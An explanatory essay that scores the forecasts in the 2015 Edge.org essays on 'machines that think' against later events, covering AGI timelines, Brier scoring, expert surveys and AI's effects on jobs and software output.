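# The 2015 Edge essays on machines that think: their forecasts on AI timelines, jobs and alien minds, compared with events

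## The 2015 Edge question and how its essays can be scored

Edge.org is a website on science and ideas founded and edited by the literary agent John Brockman. It grew out of the Reality Club, an informal circle of intellectuals who met in restaurants, lofts and living rooms to present their work and hear it challenged. The club met in person from 1981 until 1996, when Brockman moved it online. From the late 1990s he put a question to its members each year, published their short answers in January and later brought them out as a book. According to Edge's account of the custom, written for the 2014 question, he consulted three people late each summer: Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*; Kevin Kelly, who helped to launch *Wired*; and the historian of science George Dyson. The four of them looked for a question whose answers they could not predict.

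The question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" In his prompt, printed at the head of Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman began by saying that the old philosophical dispute over whether computers can "really" think had led to newer conversations about how to deal with the AI that already exists. He then warned that AIs that reached "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for minds well beyond the human, could pose existential risks and lead to what the astronomer Martin Rees had called "our final hour". He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned a few weeks earlier that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The second half of the prompt asked what the AIs might think, including whether they would want civil rights and what kind of government they would choose for us. Brockman asked his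 contributors to leave out science fiction and the history of Alan Turing, and to answer "this time with rigor". He did not ask when anything would happen or how likely it was, so a good many of the essays argue about whether to be afraid and mention dates only in passing, if at all.

### Who answered

The site received 186 responses totaling about 131,500 words, or roughly 700 words each. They vary widely. Arikha (2015), a scholar at the Warburg Institute in London, argued in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* that human thinking depends on a body and its emotions, and doubted that anyone could build such a being. The physicist Freeman Dyson replied in three sentences. Katinka Matson, an artist, sent a picture. The three founders of the AI company DeepMind wrote one essay together.

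Edge chose contributors whose work had "expanded our notion of who and what we are", so they included psychologists, physicists, curators and novelists as well as people who build AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, published a reading guide to the essays, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). The guide picked out the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers, about one in six of the total.

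According to *Edge Essay* (Omohundro, 2015), a note that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro posted on his own site, the contributors wrote without seeing one another's answers. But in an account from the year before, Edge described soliciting early responses that "seed the site" and encourage the wider group, so some contributors may have seen a few of these. In any case, the 186 essays are not independent observations, because everyone had the same prompt, several contributors argue with Bostrom by name, and some had taken part in a long exchange on "The Myth of AI" that Edge had recently run.

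### AI at the end of 2014

When the essayists wrote, AI was good at recognising things and playing games but poor at conversation. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large sets of examples, had caught the public's attention only in the previous year or so. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cited a program that could label a photograph as showing a baby with a stuffed toy. Practitioners would not have predicted this five years earlier, but he added that the program lacked the competence of a person who could write the same label. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, listed speech recognition, translation, robotic control and risk management among the routine uses of machine learning, but the newspaper columnist John Naughton complained that his dictation software had just turned the name "Bruno Latour" into "Banana till". IBM's Deep Blue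 had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2014 anyone could obtain software that challenged the strongest players. Self-driving cars existed as prototypes, one of which the advertising executive Rory Sutherland described as slow, light and made to look like a puppy on wheels. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford noted that machines still had difficulty with the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman had fooled some testers, which the archaeologist Timothy Taylor attributed to human gullibility. No language model, meaning a program trained to continue a text, could yet hold a conversation.

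### Explicit and implicit forecasts

An explicit forecast gives a date, a period or a probability, so it can be checked against events. For example, the physicist Anthony Aguirre put the chance of human-level AI, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), at about 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty.

An implicit forecast gives no date or number but still rules out an outcome or leads the reader to expect one. For example, Naughton wanted to ask his computer whether the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of how the state evolves is an extreme case of network effects, and to get an answer about as good as an average graduate student's. He wrote that this was "still a long way off". Chatbots now answer such questions, but whether that contradicts him depends on how long he meant by "a long way" in January 2015, which he did not say.

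Some numbers in the essays come from other people. Omohundro reported a prediction by the consultancy McKinsey that AI and robotics would create more than 50 trillion dollars of economic value by 2025. He added that, if the figure was accurate, investment should soon rise dramatically. Only the conditional claim about investment counts as his own forecast.

Readers can also easily infer a forecast that the writer did not make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, devoted his essay to the difficulty of giving a superintelligence good goals, but he stated that his concern did not mean he expected one soon.

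### Four verdicts

Each claim, explicit or implicit, can receive one of four verdicts:

- Borne out: the claim could have failed, and what happened fits an ordinary reading of its words. A sentence that almost any future would satisfy does not qualify.
- Contradicted: something that the claim ruled out has happened, or a deadline has passed without the promised event.
- Still open: the claim is clear enough for events to settle, but its time has not run out. Maximilian Schich, who works on arts and technology, guessed that in 200 years the thinking machines of 2015 would look as primitive as the original mechanical Turk. That leaves until 2215.
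- Cannot be scored: no observation that reasonable people could agree on would settle the matter, because the claim concerns something with no accepted test, such as whether a machine has experiences, or because its wording is too loose.

A forecast's wording limits how it can be scored. A single machine could disprove a claim that such a machine will never exist, but no number of years without one can prove it, so Arikha's doubt that anyone will replicate an embodied, emotional being can at best stay open. Events could confirm but never refute a positive claim with no deadline, such as the neuroscientist Kate Jeffery's statement that "of course" machine intelligence can approximate the human kind.

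Giving a date does not always make a statement easier to score. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", but added "just as it always has been". He was making fun of other people's forecasts, not predicting human-level AI for 2030 to 2040. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that the conceptual breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that hardly any course of events in his listeners' lifetimes could have shown him wrong.

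### Scoring a probability

Where a forecast comes with a probability, "right" and "wrong" are too coarse. Things to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen about one time in ten, and when one of them does happen she has not made a mistake. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who assigns 50% to every event scores 0.25 each time. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

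Suppose an essayist had said in January 2015 that a driverless taxi service had a 20% chance of opening in her city by the end of 2020. Her score would be (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if no service opened and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if one did.

Because the error is squared, she can expect the best score by stating what she really believes. If she believes the chance is 20% and says so, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she rounds it down to a flat "no", her expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20, which is worse.

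One forecast, however, is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Two people who gave 1% and 5% to an event that did not happen score 0.0001 and 0.0025, and nobody could tell from those scores which of them understood the subject. One or two probabilities from an essayist are too few to separate judgement from luck.

### What counts as human-level

Most of the argument over timelines concerns human-level AI, and the essayists who defined it did so differently. Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, defined it as matching a typical person in every, or almost every, kind of intellectual activity, and perhaps surpassing everyone in a few. Aguirre required a machine that can form abstract concepts from experience, reason and plan with them, and act on the results. Michael Vassar, of the medical research firm MetaMed, took thinking to cover everything people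 do with their brains, including writing a novel, seducing a lover and building a company.

A program that proves theorems and runs a software project unaided, but fails at a handful of things any adult can manage, would arguably meet Aguirre's definition. It might also meet Shanahan's, which includes the word "almost", but it would fail Vassar's. A forecaster who had given human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by that date would get a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible, if the judge accepted the program, and 0.0025 if the judge rejected it. A verdict on human-level AI therefore means little without the definition used.

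Earlier AI forecasts have the same problem. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many published predictions and read them in context. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, made one of the most quoted in 1960, when he predicted that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face. Muehlhauser concluded that it was not clear Simon had human-level AI in mind, although the quotation on its own looks like a failed forecast of it.

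### The limits of scoring essays

The Edge essays are opinion pieces, and most give no date. Brockman wanted to provoke people into thoughts they would not normally have, which suits a salon but does little to encourage careful estimates. Contributors had 700 words and a general audience, so they had good reason to write an argument or a joke rather than a forecast.

The contributors also don't represent any wider group. Brockman and his circle picked them, so a tally of their opinions would mostly reflect whom he knew and found interesting. Counting only the 32 computing essays would not fix this, and MIRI itself warned against treating that group as uniquely qualified to predict AI, because psychology, neuroscience and economics also bear heavily on the question. Muehlhauser met a similar problem in a collection of 65 published forecasts. About 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists,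 a close-knit set of futurists of the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. He thought people with other social networks might have found quite different forecasts. Well-known members of a field can also give a misleading impression of what their colleagues think. Early AI is popularly remembered mostly for the optimism of Simon and his fellow pioneer Marvin Minsky, but when Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 42% of them expected adult human-level systems to take more than fifty years.

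Hindsight is harder to guard against, because it affects the reader. Someone who knows how things turned out tends to read a vague sentence as more precise than it was, and so as clearly right or clearly wrong. The reporter John Markoff wrote in his Edge essay that "conversational computers are emerging that are all too human". He was describing the software assistants and avatars of 2014, but in 2026 the line looks like foresight about chatbots. Repetition can also distort how a forecast is judged. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and the line became a stock example of AI hype. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found the article full of errors, including a reference to "Ronald Turing". Muehlhauser was just as wary of his own judgement. He admired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's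 attack on the AI of 1965 as largely correct, but conceded that he could never know what he would have thought of it without knowledge of the next fifty years.

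## When human-level AI would arrive

Very few contributors to Edge were specific enough about when human-level AI would arrive for their forecasts to be checked. Anthony Aguirre's two probabilities are the clearest exception. Others wrote "soon", "many decades" or "the foreseeable future", and many of the essays on consciousness, ethics or law don't suggest a date at all. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who headed the new Future of Life Institute, reported that most AI researchers at a recent conference put the odds of human-level machines "during our lifetime" above 50%, but he gave no figure of his own.

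### Never, or not in the foreseeable future

Freeman Dyson did not believe that thinking machines existed or were likely to exist "in the foreseeable future". He gave no reasons, and added that he was often wrong. Noga Arikha based her doubt on the body and its emotions. She thought no amount of microtechnology would reproduce the neurotransmitters, enzymes and hormones through which brains work.

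Bruce Parker, a visiting professor at the Stevens Institute of Technology, argued that evolution took 3.5 billion years to produce only one species capable of abstract, self-aware thought. He added that nobody knows how the brain's "software" works, and that faster computers only run existing programs more quickly. A programmer could try to evolve a mind instead, but would first have to make a machine "want" something in a way that selects for intelligence. Parker expected genetic engineering to succeed sooner, because researchers can identify genes for intelligence before they understand what the genes do.

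Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion through economics. He accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but wrote that "we will probably never see the sustained technological and economic motivation" to build one. He argued that the inventors of the car did not need to duplicate the horse, and that a system that predicts epidemics or drives a car can pay for itself without general intelligence. Events since then have gone against his premise about motivation. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of 100 billion dollars a year, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated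 it* (2026). Pinker could reply that customers are paying for useful tools rather than for an artificial person. But both companies name general intelligence as their goal, so the motivation he doubted now exists, whether or not they succeed.

The Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli titled his essay "Self-aware AI? Not in 1,000 years!" His forecast cannot be scored because there is no accepted test for self-awareness.

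### Possible, but a long way off

DeepMind's founders believed human-level AI was possible and were trying to build it, but they didn't expect it soon. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wrote that some people had become too optimistic in thinking it might be "just around the corner". They expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power and ideas from machine learning and neuroscience. Their caution deserves some weight, because company founders usually have more to gain from promising quick results.

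The denial proved correct, as no system that most people would call human-level appeared in the next several years. "A generation" is less precise, but if it means about 25 years, it runs to 2040. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited five-year predictions of AGI from executives including Hassabis, who now leads Google DeepMind. That would put AGI at about 2030, fifteen years after the essay and somewhat sooner than he and his co-founders suggested.

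Athena Vouloumanos, who studies infant cognition at New York University, argued that if we cannot yet understand how a two-year-old thinks, machines that think like humans are "probably many decades away". Her argument assumes that engineers must understand a mind before they can build one. In the same collection, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan gave a reason to doubt this assumption. They wrote that engineers had already built machines they did not understand, because a learning algorithm takes billions of steps and produces behaviour that nobody can work out from the program.

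Aguirre started from the same fact as Parker. Evolution has produced technological intelligence once, through millions of generations of creatures interacting with one another and with a rich environment. He suspected that an equally capable artificial agent would need almost as much computation as evolution had used, which would stay out of reach for many decades even if computers kept improving exponentially. Parker concluded that it might never happen. Aguirre allowed for being wrong, and described his figures as essentially the product of two probabilities:

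P(AGI) ≈ P(his analysis is wrong) × P(AGI, according to AI experts)

If the experts gave AGI a 50% chance within thirty years, his 10% would imply a one-in-five chance that his argument failed. The 50% is not far from expert estimates at the time. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) described a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine able to do most human professions would arrive between 2040 and 2050.

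### Aguirre's score

Aguirre's first deadline passed in January 2025. By then, language models could reason through some problems and carry out short plans, but few people would have said they met his definition, which also requires a machine to form its own concepts from experience. So on the ordinary reading, the outcome was "no". The table compares his Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, with that of a hypothetical forecaster who said 10%.

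| Forecast for January 2025 | Score if no AGI | Score if AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Aguirre) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |

Aguirre did better by 0.0099, but this is very weak evidence about which of them understood AI better. The chance of seeing no AGI was 99% if Aguirre's 1% was the right probability and 90% if 10% was right, so the outcome favours Aguirre by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A reader who trusted the two forecasters equally in 2015 should now put the chance that Aguirre had the better number at 52%. If AGI had arrived, the same reader should have put that chance at 9%.

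His other forecast, 10% within thirty years, runs until January 2045. It will score 0.01 or 0.81.

### Eventually, at an unknown date

Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had set off much of the debate, wrote in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that machines would probably one day think better than humans, but that there was little information about how far away that was. He thought the sensible response was "a broad probability distribution over possible arrival dates". Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist at the MIT Media Lab, saw no fundamental barrier to human-like AI but also found it hard to guess how long it would take.

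Bostrom's distribution is a reasonable way to treat ignorance and is unlikely to prove badly wrong, but he attached no numbers to it, so it can't be scored. He did make one claim that events could test, which was that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would most likely be quicker than the step from the AI of 2015 to human level. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, for example, superintelligence would have to follow within fifteen years, before 2045, for the claim to hold. He added, however, that "human-level" might not mean very much for some kinds of system.

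In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), Martin Rees wrote that people disagreed over "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel", and that the more cautious expected the change to take centuries rather than decades. The difference hardly matters to an astronomer, since the Earth has billions of years ahead of it, but it matters a good deal to anyone alive now. Rees also understated the disagreement, since Arikha and Parker doubted that machines would ever reach human-level intelligence.

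### Those who expected it soon

A few contributors wrote as though the change was close. Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, declared that "machines that think are here" and that humans were "about to lose the position of the most intelligent species on Earth". He gave no date. He was wrong if "about to" meant within five years, but he could have meant twenty. The reporter John Markoff expected AI to "soon" imitate much of what people do, physically and intellectually, but saw no evidence that machines were about to think in a human sense.

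The physicist Garrett Lisi thought computers would "possibly" exceed the computing power of the human brain before the middle of the century. He expected that they would eventually be able to simulate a brain by brute force, even without any great advance in understanding intelligence, but he gave no date for that.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys and forecasting panels avoid some of these difficulties because everyone answers the same question, but the question varies between surveys. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *2022 AI expert survey results* gives the forecast dates from the first two rounds, and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress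 in AI* (2023) describes the third, which used nearly identical questions.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a different definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial product that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The product may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that could not fold laundry could still qualify as AGI under this definition, but not as HLMI, which covers every task.

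| Survey | Respondents | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2059 or 2060, depending on the analysis |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | The same survey | Machines able to take over every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
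| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI experts | AGI as LEAP defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

Only the three HLMI rows form a series. The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in the next survey round.

The two rows for 2023 look contradictory. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation, yet the second date is 69 years later. The wording of the questions seems to be responsible. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants were asked about HLMI and others about full automation of labor, and that the second group gave much later dates, as in earlier rounds. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture the hardest job to automate, while people asked about machine intelligence picture a capable computer. Whatever the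 cause, the gap is a reason not to treat 2047 as the field's considered opinion, since a researcher who had received the other question might well have given a date in the next century.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, in September 2026. As the title indicates, opinion had shifted toward an earlier arrival.

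LEAP's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, so the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40%. They gave a 25% conditional chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20% overall. They were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it arrives. The panel's superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a conditional median of 2047.

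Other groups expect it much sooner. In July 2026 the community median on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, put the first general AI system in November 2030. That question is decided by whether a system passes a set list of tests, with no price limit and no vote by a panel, so the twenty-year gap between this forecast and LEAP's is partly due to differences in what people were asked. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 run by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, participants' median forecast for HLMI was 2030, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants as, roughly, junior AI professionals, many of them worried about extinction. They are not representative of the field, though their forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were about right.

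The title *AI 2027* has also caused some confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI when they published, while their medians were later. These are consistent, because a person can give 2027 a higher probability than any other year and still think AGI will probably come later.

### Too slow or too fast?

Nobody can score the long-range dates yet, but the same forecasters also made short-range predictions about AI. In October 2026, Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of these predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less.

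His own forecasts greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, but models had already passed 50% by the end of 2025.

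The research organisation METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human expert effort, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In LEAP's survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected this figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

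The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%, giving him a Brier score of 0.86. Progress had sped up in 2024 and continued at the faster rate, but Todd could not tell whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He attributes his errors partly to this compromise.

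Other evidence suggests that forecasts have been too optimistic. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by September 2026 four of the five it had settled were wrong. These included predictions of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and of AI writing 90% of code by the same year. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results are partly consistent with Todd's, since he also found company leaders slightly over-optimistic, with what they promised in six months tending to take six to eighteen. The Ledger collects bold claims by famous people with tight deadlines, while Todd mostly looked at the middle of a large group.

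Neither record settles when AGI will arrive. Todd's tests measure mathematics, programming and revenue. A forecaster can underestimate the speed of progress on all three and still be right that the last few abilities needed for AGI will take decades.

When human-level AI arrives depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. In 2015 Steve Omohundro expected the "next generation" of systems to improve their own software, probably quickly. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was more cautious, arguing that a runaway process would need a system that could run experiments, discover new shortcuts for hard computations, use them to design better algorithms and hardware, and then give the results the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle. He knew of no system that had done the last of these. By November 2026 the idea had reached the trade press, where Croxton (2026), in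 *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research. A month earlier, however, Epoch AI had found that models failed to match a recent training method devised by human researchers. Dietterich's cycle requires this kind of discovery. The finding counts against the shortest timelines more than the long ones, since it shows only what the models of 2026 could do on one problem.

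### Verdicts that turn on the definition

The choice of definition matters most for Aguirre's forecast. A lenient judge could say that agents which work for hours on a software project and find new mathematical proofs already meet his definition. In that case, the event he gave a 10% chance of happening within thirty years happened in under twelve, and his forecast would score 0.81. A judge who read "general-purpose" as strictly as LEAP does would leave the forecast open, possibly until 2045.

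On the lenient reading, human-level AI arrived sooner than the "generation" that DeepMind's founders forecast, and Rees's cautious colleagues, who expected to wait centuries, would also be wrong. On the strict reading, that generation still has years left, and neither forecast has yet been proved wrong.

Dyson's forecast is harder to judge because he never said what he meant by thinking. If solving an unfamiliar problem by reasoning counts as thinking, events have contradicted him, unless by "foreseeable future" he meant only a few years. If thinking requires subjective experience, his claim cannot be checked. Vouloumanos wrote of machines that think "like humans", so a system that reached the same answers in a different way would not necessarily contradict her.

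## What AI would do to jobs and society

Most of the Edge essayists who mentioned work gave it a few sentences in an essay about something else, and hardly any attached a date. This makes their forecasts about work harder to check, though they should still be easier to check than forecasts about human-level AI because governments publish employment figures every month.

The most specific economic figure is McKinsey's 50 trillion dollars by 2025, which Omohundro quoted cautiously in his essay. A few months earlier, in *Society International Talk*, Omohundro (2014) had called 50 to 100 trillion dollars by 2025 "likely" and noted that this was comparable to the world's yearly output. In August 2016, a notice on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *AIBrain Talk* (2016), gave 50 trillion as the total for "the next 10 years", which moved the deadline to about 2026.

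The forecast of 50 trillion dollars over the eleven years from 2014 to 2025 averages about 4.5 trillion a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026 was about a fortieth of that. The comparison is rough, because the forecast covered robotics and every other use of AI, and because people can gain more from a product than they pay for it. Omohundro did not say how to count that gain, so the forecast cannot be checked. Investment did rise dramatically, as he expected if the figure was right.

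### Mass displacement

In *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (2015), Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, described unemployment and income inequality as "the most serious concern" about future AI systems. He argued that the agricultural and industrial revolutions had also changed what people meant by work, but over generations, and had always led to new jobs. AI might bring a similar change within years, and society would then need safety nets. He wrote that this could happen "soon" but did not predict that it would.

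Joscha Bach was more definite, writing that AI was going to replace administrators, engineers, scientists, designers, advertisers "and of course AI programmers". He argued that generally intelligent machines would be cheap to deploy once they were feasible, so competition would force every large organisation to use them or risk extinction. He expected many narrower systems to come first, and thought people could adapt to those. Hans Ulrich Obrist, a curator at the Serpentine Gallery in London, told Edge that machines would "soon" do many jobs better and more cheaply than people.

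Mass unemployment has not followed, at least in the United States. The unemployment rate there was 5.7% in January 2015, when the essays appeared, 4.5% in November 2025 and 4.0% in November 2026. But hiring has been weak. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its earlier counts for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The unemployment rate can stay low when hiring is weak because it leaves out people who are not looking for work.

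The weakness is concentrated in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, described a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The researchers extended the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 and found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers had never been hired, rather than having lost a job.

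The researchers cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates had risen and companies were still shrinking after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution, since white-collar employment was already falling in the spring of 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies had reorganised their work around it. The same report found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. This is better evidence that AI affected employment than the 1.5 million figure, because higher interest rates should have reduced hiring in other industries too, though not necessarily by as much.

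### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with occupations where it can do few. In the August 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The 13% figure accounts for changes that affected each firm as a whole, so a general hiring freeze at some companies would not explain it.

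*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbot use had no measurable effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. In 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI whether they used chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the data ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

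Both results can be right. The American researchers counted how many young people had jobs, while the Danish researchers mainly tracked the pay and hours of people of all ages who already had them. If a company responds to AI by hiring fewer graduates, the first method will detect it, but the second can easily miss it because graduates who are never hired aren't in the sample. The Danish data also end earlier, and Denmark's labour market differs from the American one. But the Danish researchers knew who used AI, while the Americans had to infer its influence from the type of job, so something else that affected the same occupations could account for part of their 13%.

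Norvig only raised the possibility of high unemployment, so the low unemployment so far does not contradict him. His concern about the speed of change looks better founded, but the people harmed seem to be those trying to start a career. It is too early to judge Bach's list. He gave no date, and AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until well into the next century. If Obrist meant five years by "soon", his forecast has failed. If he meant ten or fifteen, the answer depends on whether a machine that does most of the tasks in a job can do the job.

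### Adjustment and gains

Gregory Benford thought people would cope with automation. Software had already replaced middle managers, secretaries and route planners, he wrote, and most of them had moved on to something else. He acknowledged that many young Europeans were out of work. His larger worry was that cleverer machines might destroy people's confidence in themselves, though he considered this a small danger for most. US unemployment figures so far support his view that people would cope. But his argument was about people who lose one job and find another, so it applies less to graduates who cannot find a first one.

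Scott Draves, a software artist, expected humans and computers to become symbiotic, because in evolution old systems had usually survived and new ones had developed to work with them. Almost any future in which people still use computers would fit this forecast, so it cannot be tested against events.

Garrett Lisi was optimistic for economic reasons. The first superhuman machines would be expensive and need enormous amounts of electricity, and in a capitalist economy they could pay for this only by selling people things they wanted. He predicted that machines would gradually take over corporate decisions, and that the result would be cheap goods and more leisure. He was much more afraid of a superintelligence run by a government, which can tax and coerce people instead of serving them. AI now does require a lot of money and electricity, but people still run the companies, so his forecast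 remains open. He also did not explain how people who lost their work to machines would pay for even cheap goods.

Athena Vouloumanos expected machines to take over drudgery first, including cooking, grocery shopping and house cleaning. Programming, much of our other work and perhaps art would follow if machines one day became capable of sophisticated human thinking. So far the order has been the reverse. AI writes software and makes pictures, but most people still clean their own homes, and the American jobs that have disappeared are in offices. Vouloumanos could reply that her forecast started from machines "thinking for real", which they have not yet begun to do. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast about the jobs people would keep has been more accurate on this point.

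### Why more code does not mean as much more software

Bach included AI programmers among the workers he predicted AI would replace. Software developers are a good group in which to check that prediction because they took up AI earlier than most professions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

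The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing code takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part *k* times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

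Output compared with before = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

An increase of 180% means that *k* is 2.8. If writing code was 36% of the work, output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.30, or 30%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output could rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test them. Nobody measured the 36% share, which is the value that makes the two findings fit.

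Other factors may also contribute. AI makes it easy to start projects that nobody finishes. Developers who have to double their pull requests can split one change into two, which would not show up in the low rate of reversals. Downloads depend on users, who have no more time to try new programs than they had before.

For employment, the 30% rise in software released matters more than the 180% rise in coding activity. A company that can release 30% more software with the same staff may sell more of it or employ fewer people, depending on whether customers want more. The 180% rise does not mean that one programmer can now do the work of nearly three.

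### Who owns the machines

Some essayists cared less about the number of jobs than about who would receive the income from the machines. The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris asked readers to imagine a superhuman AI that did exactly what its owners wanted. It would free people from drudgery and most intellectual work. Because it could build more machines like itself, the price of a new one would fall toward the cost of its raw materials. Unless the owners shared the wealth it produced, a few people would be unimaginably rich and the rest "free to starve". Harris pointed out that no law of economics guarantees that people will find jobs no matter what technology can do.

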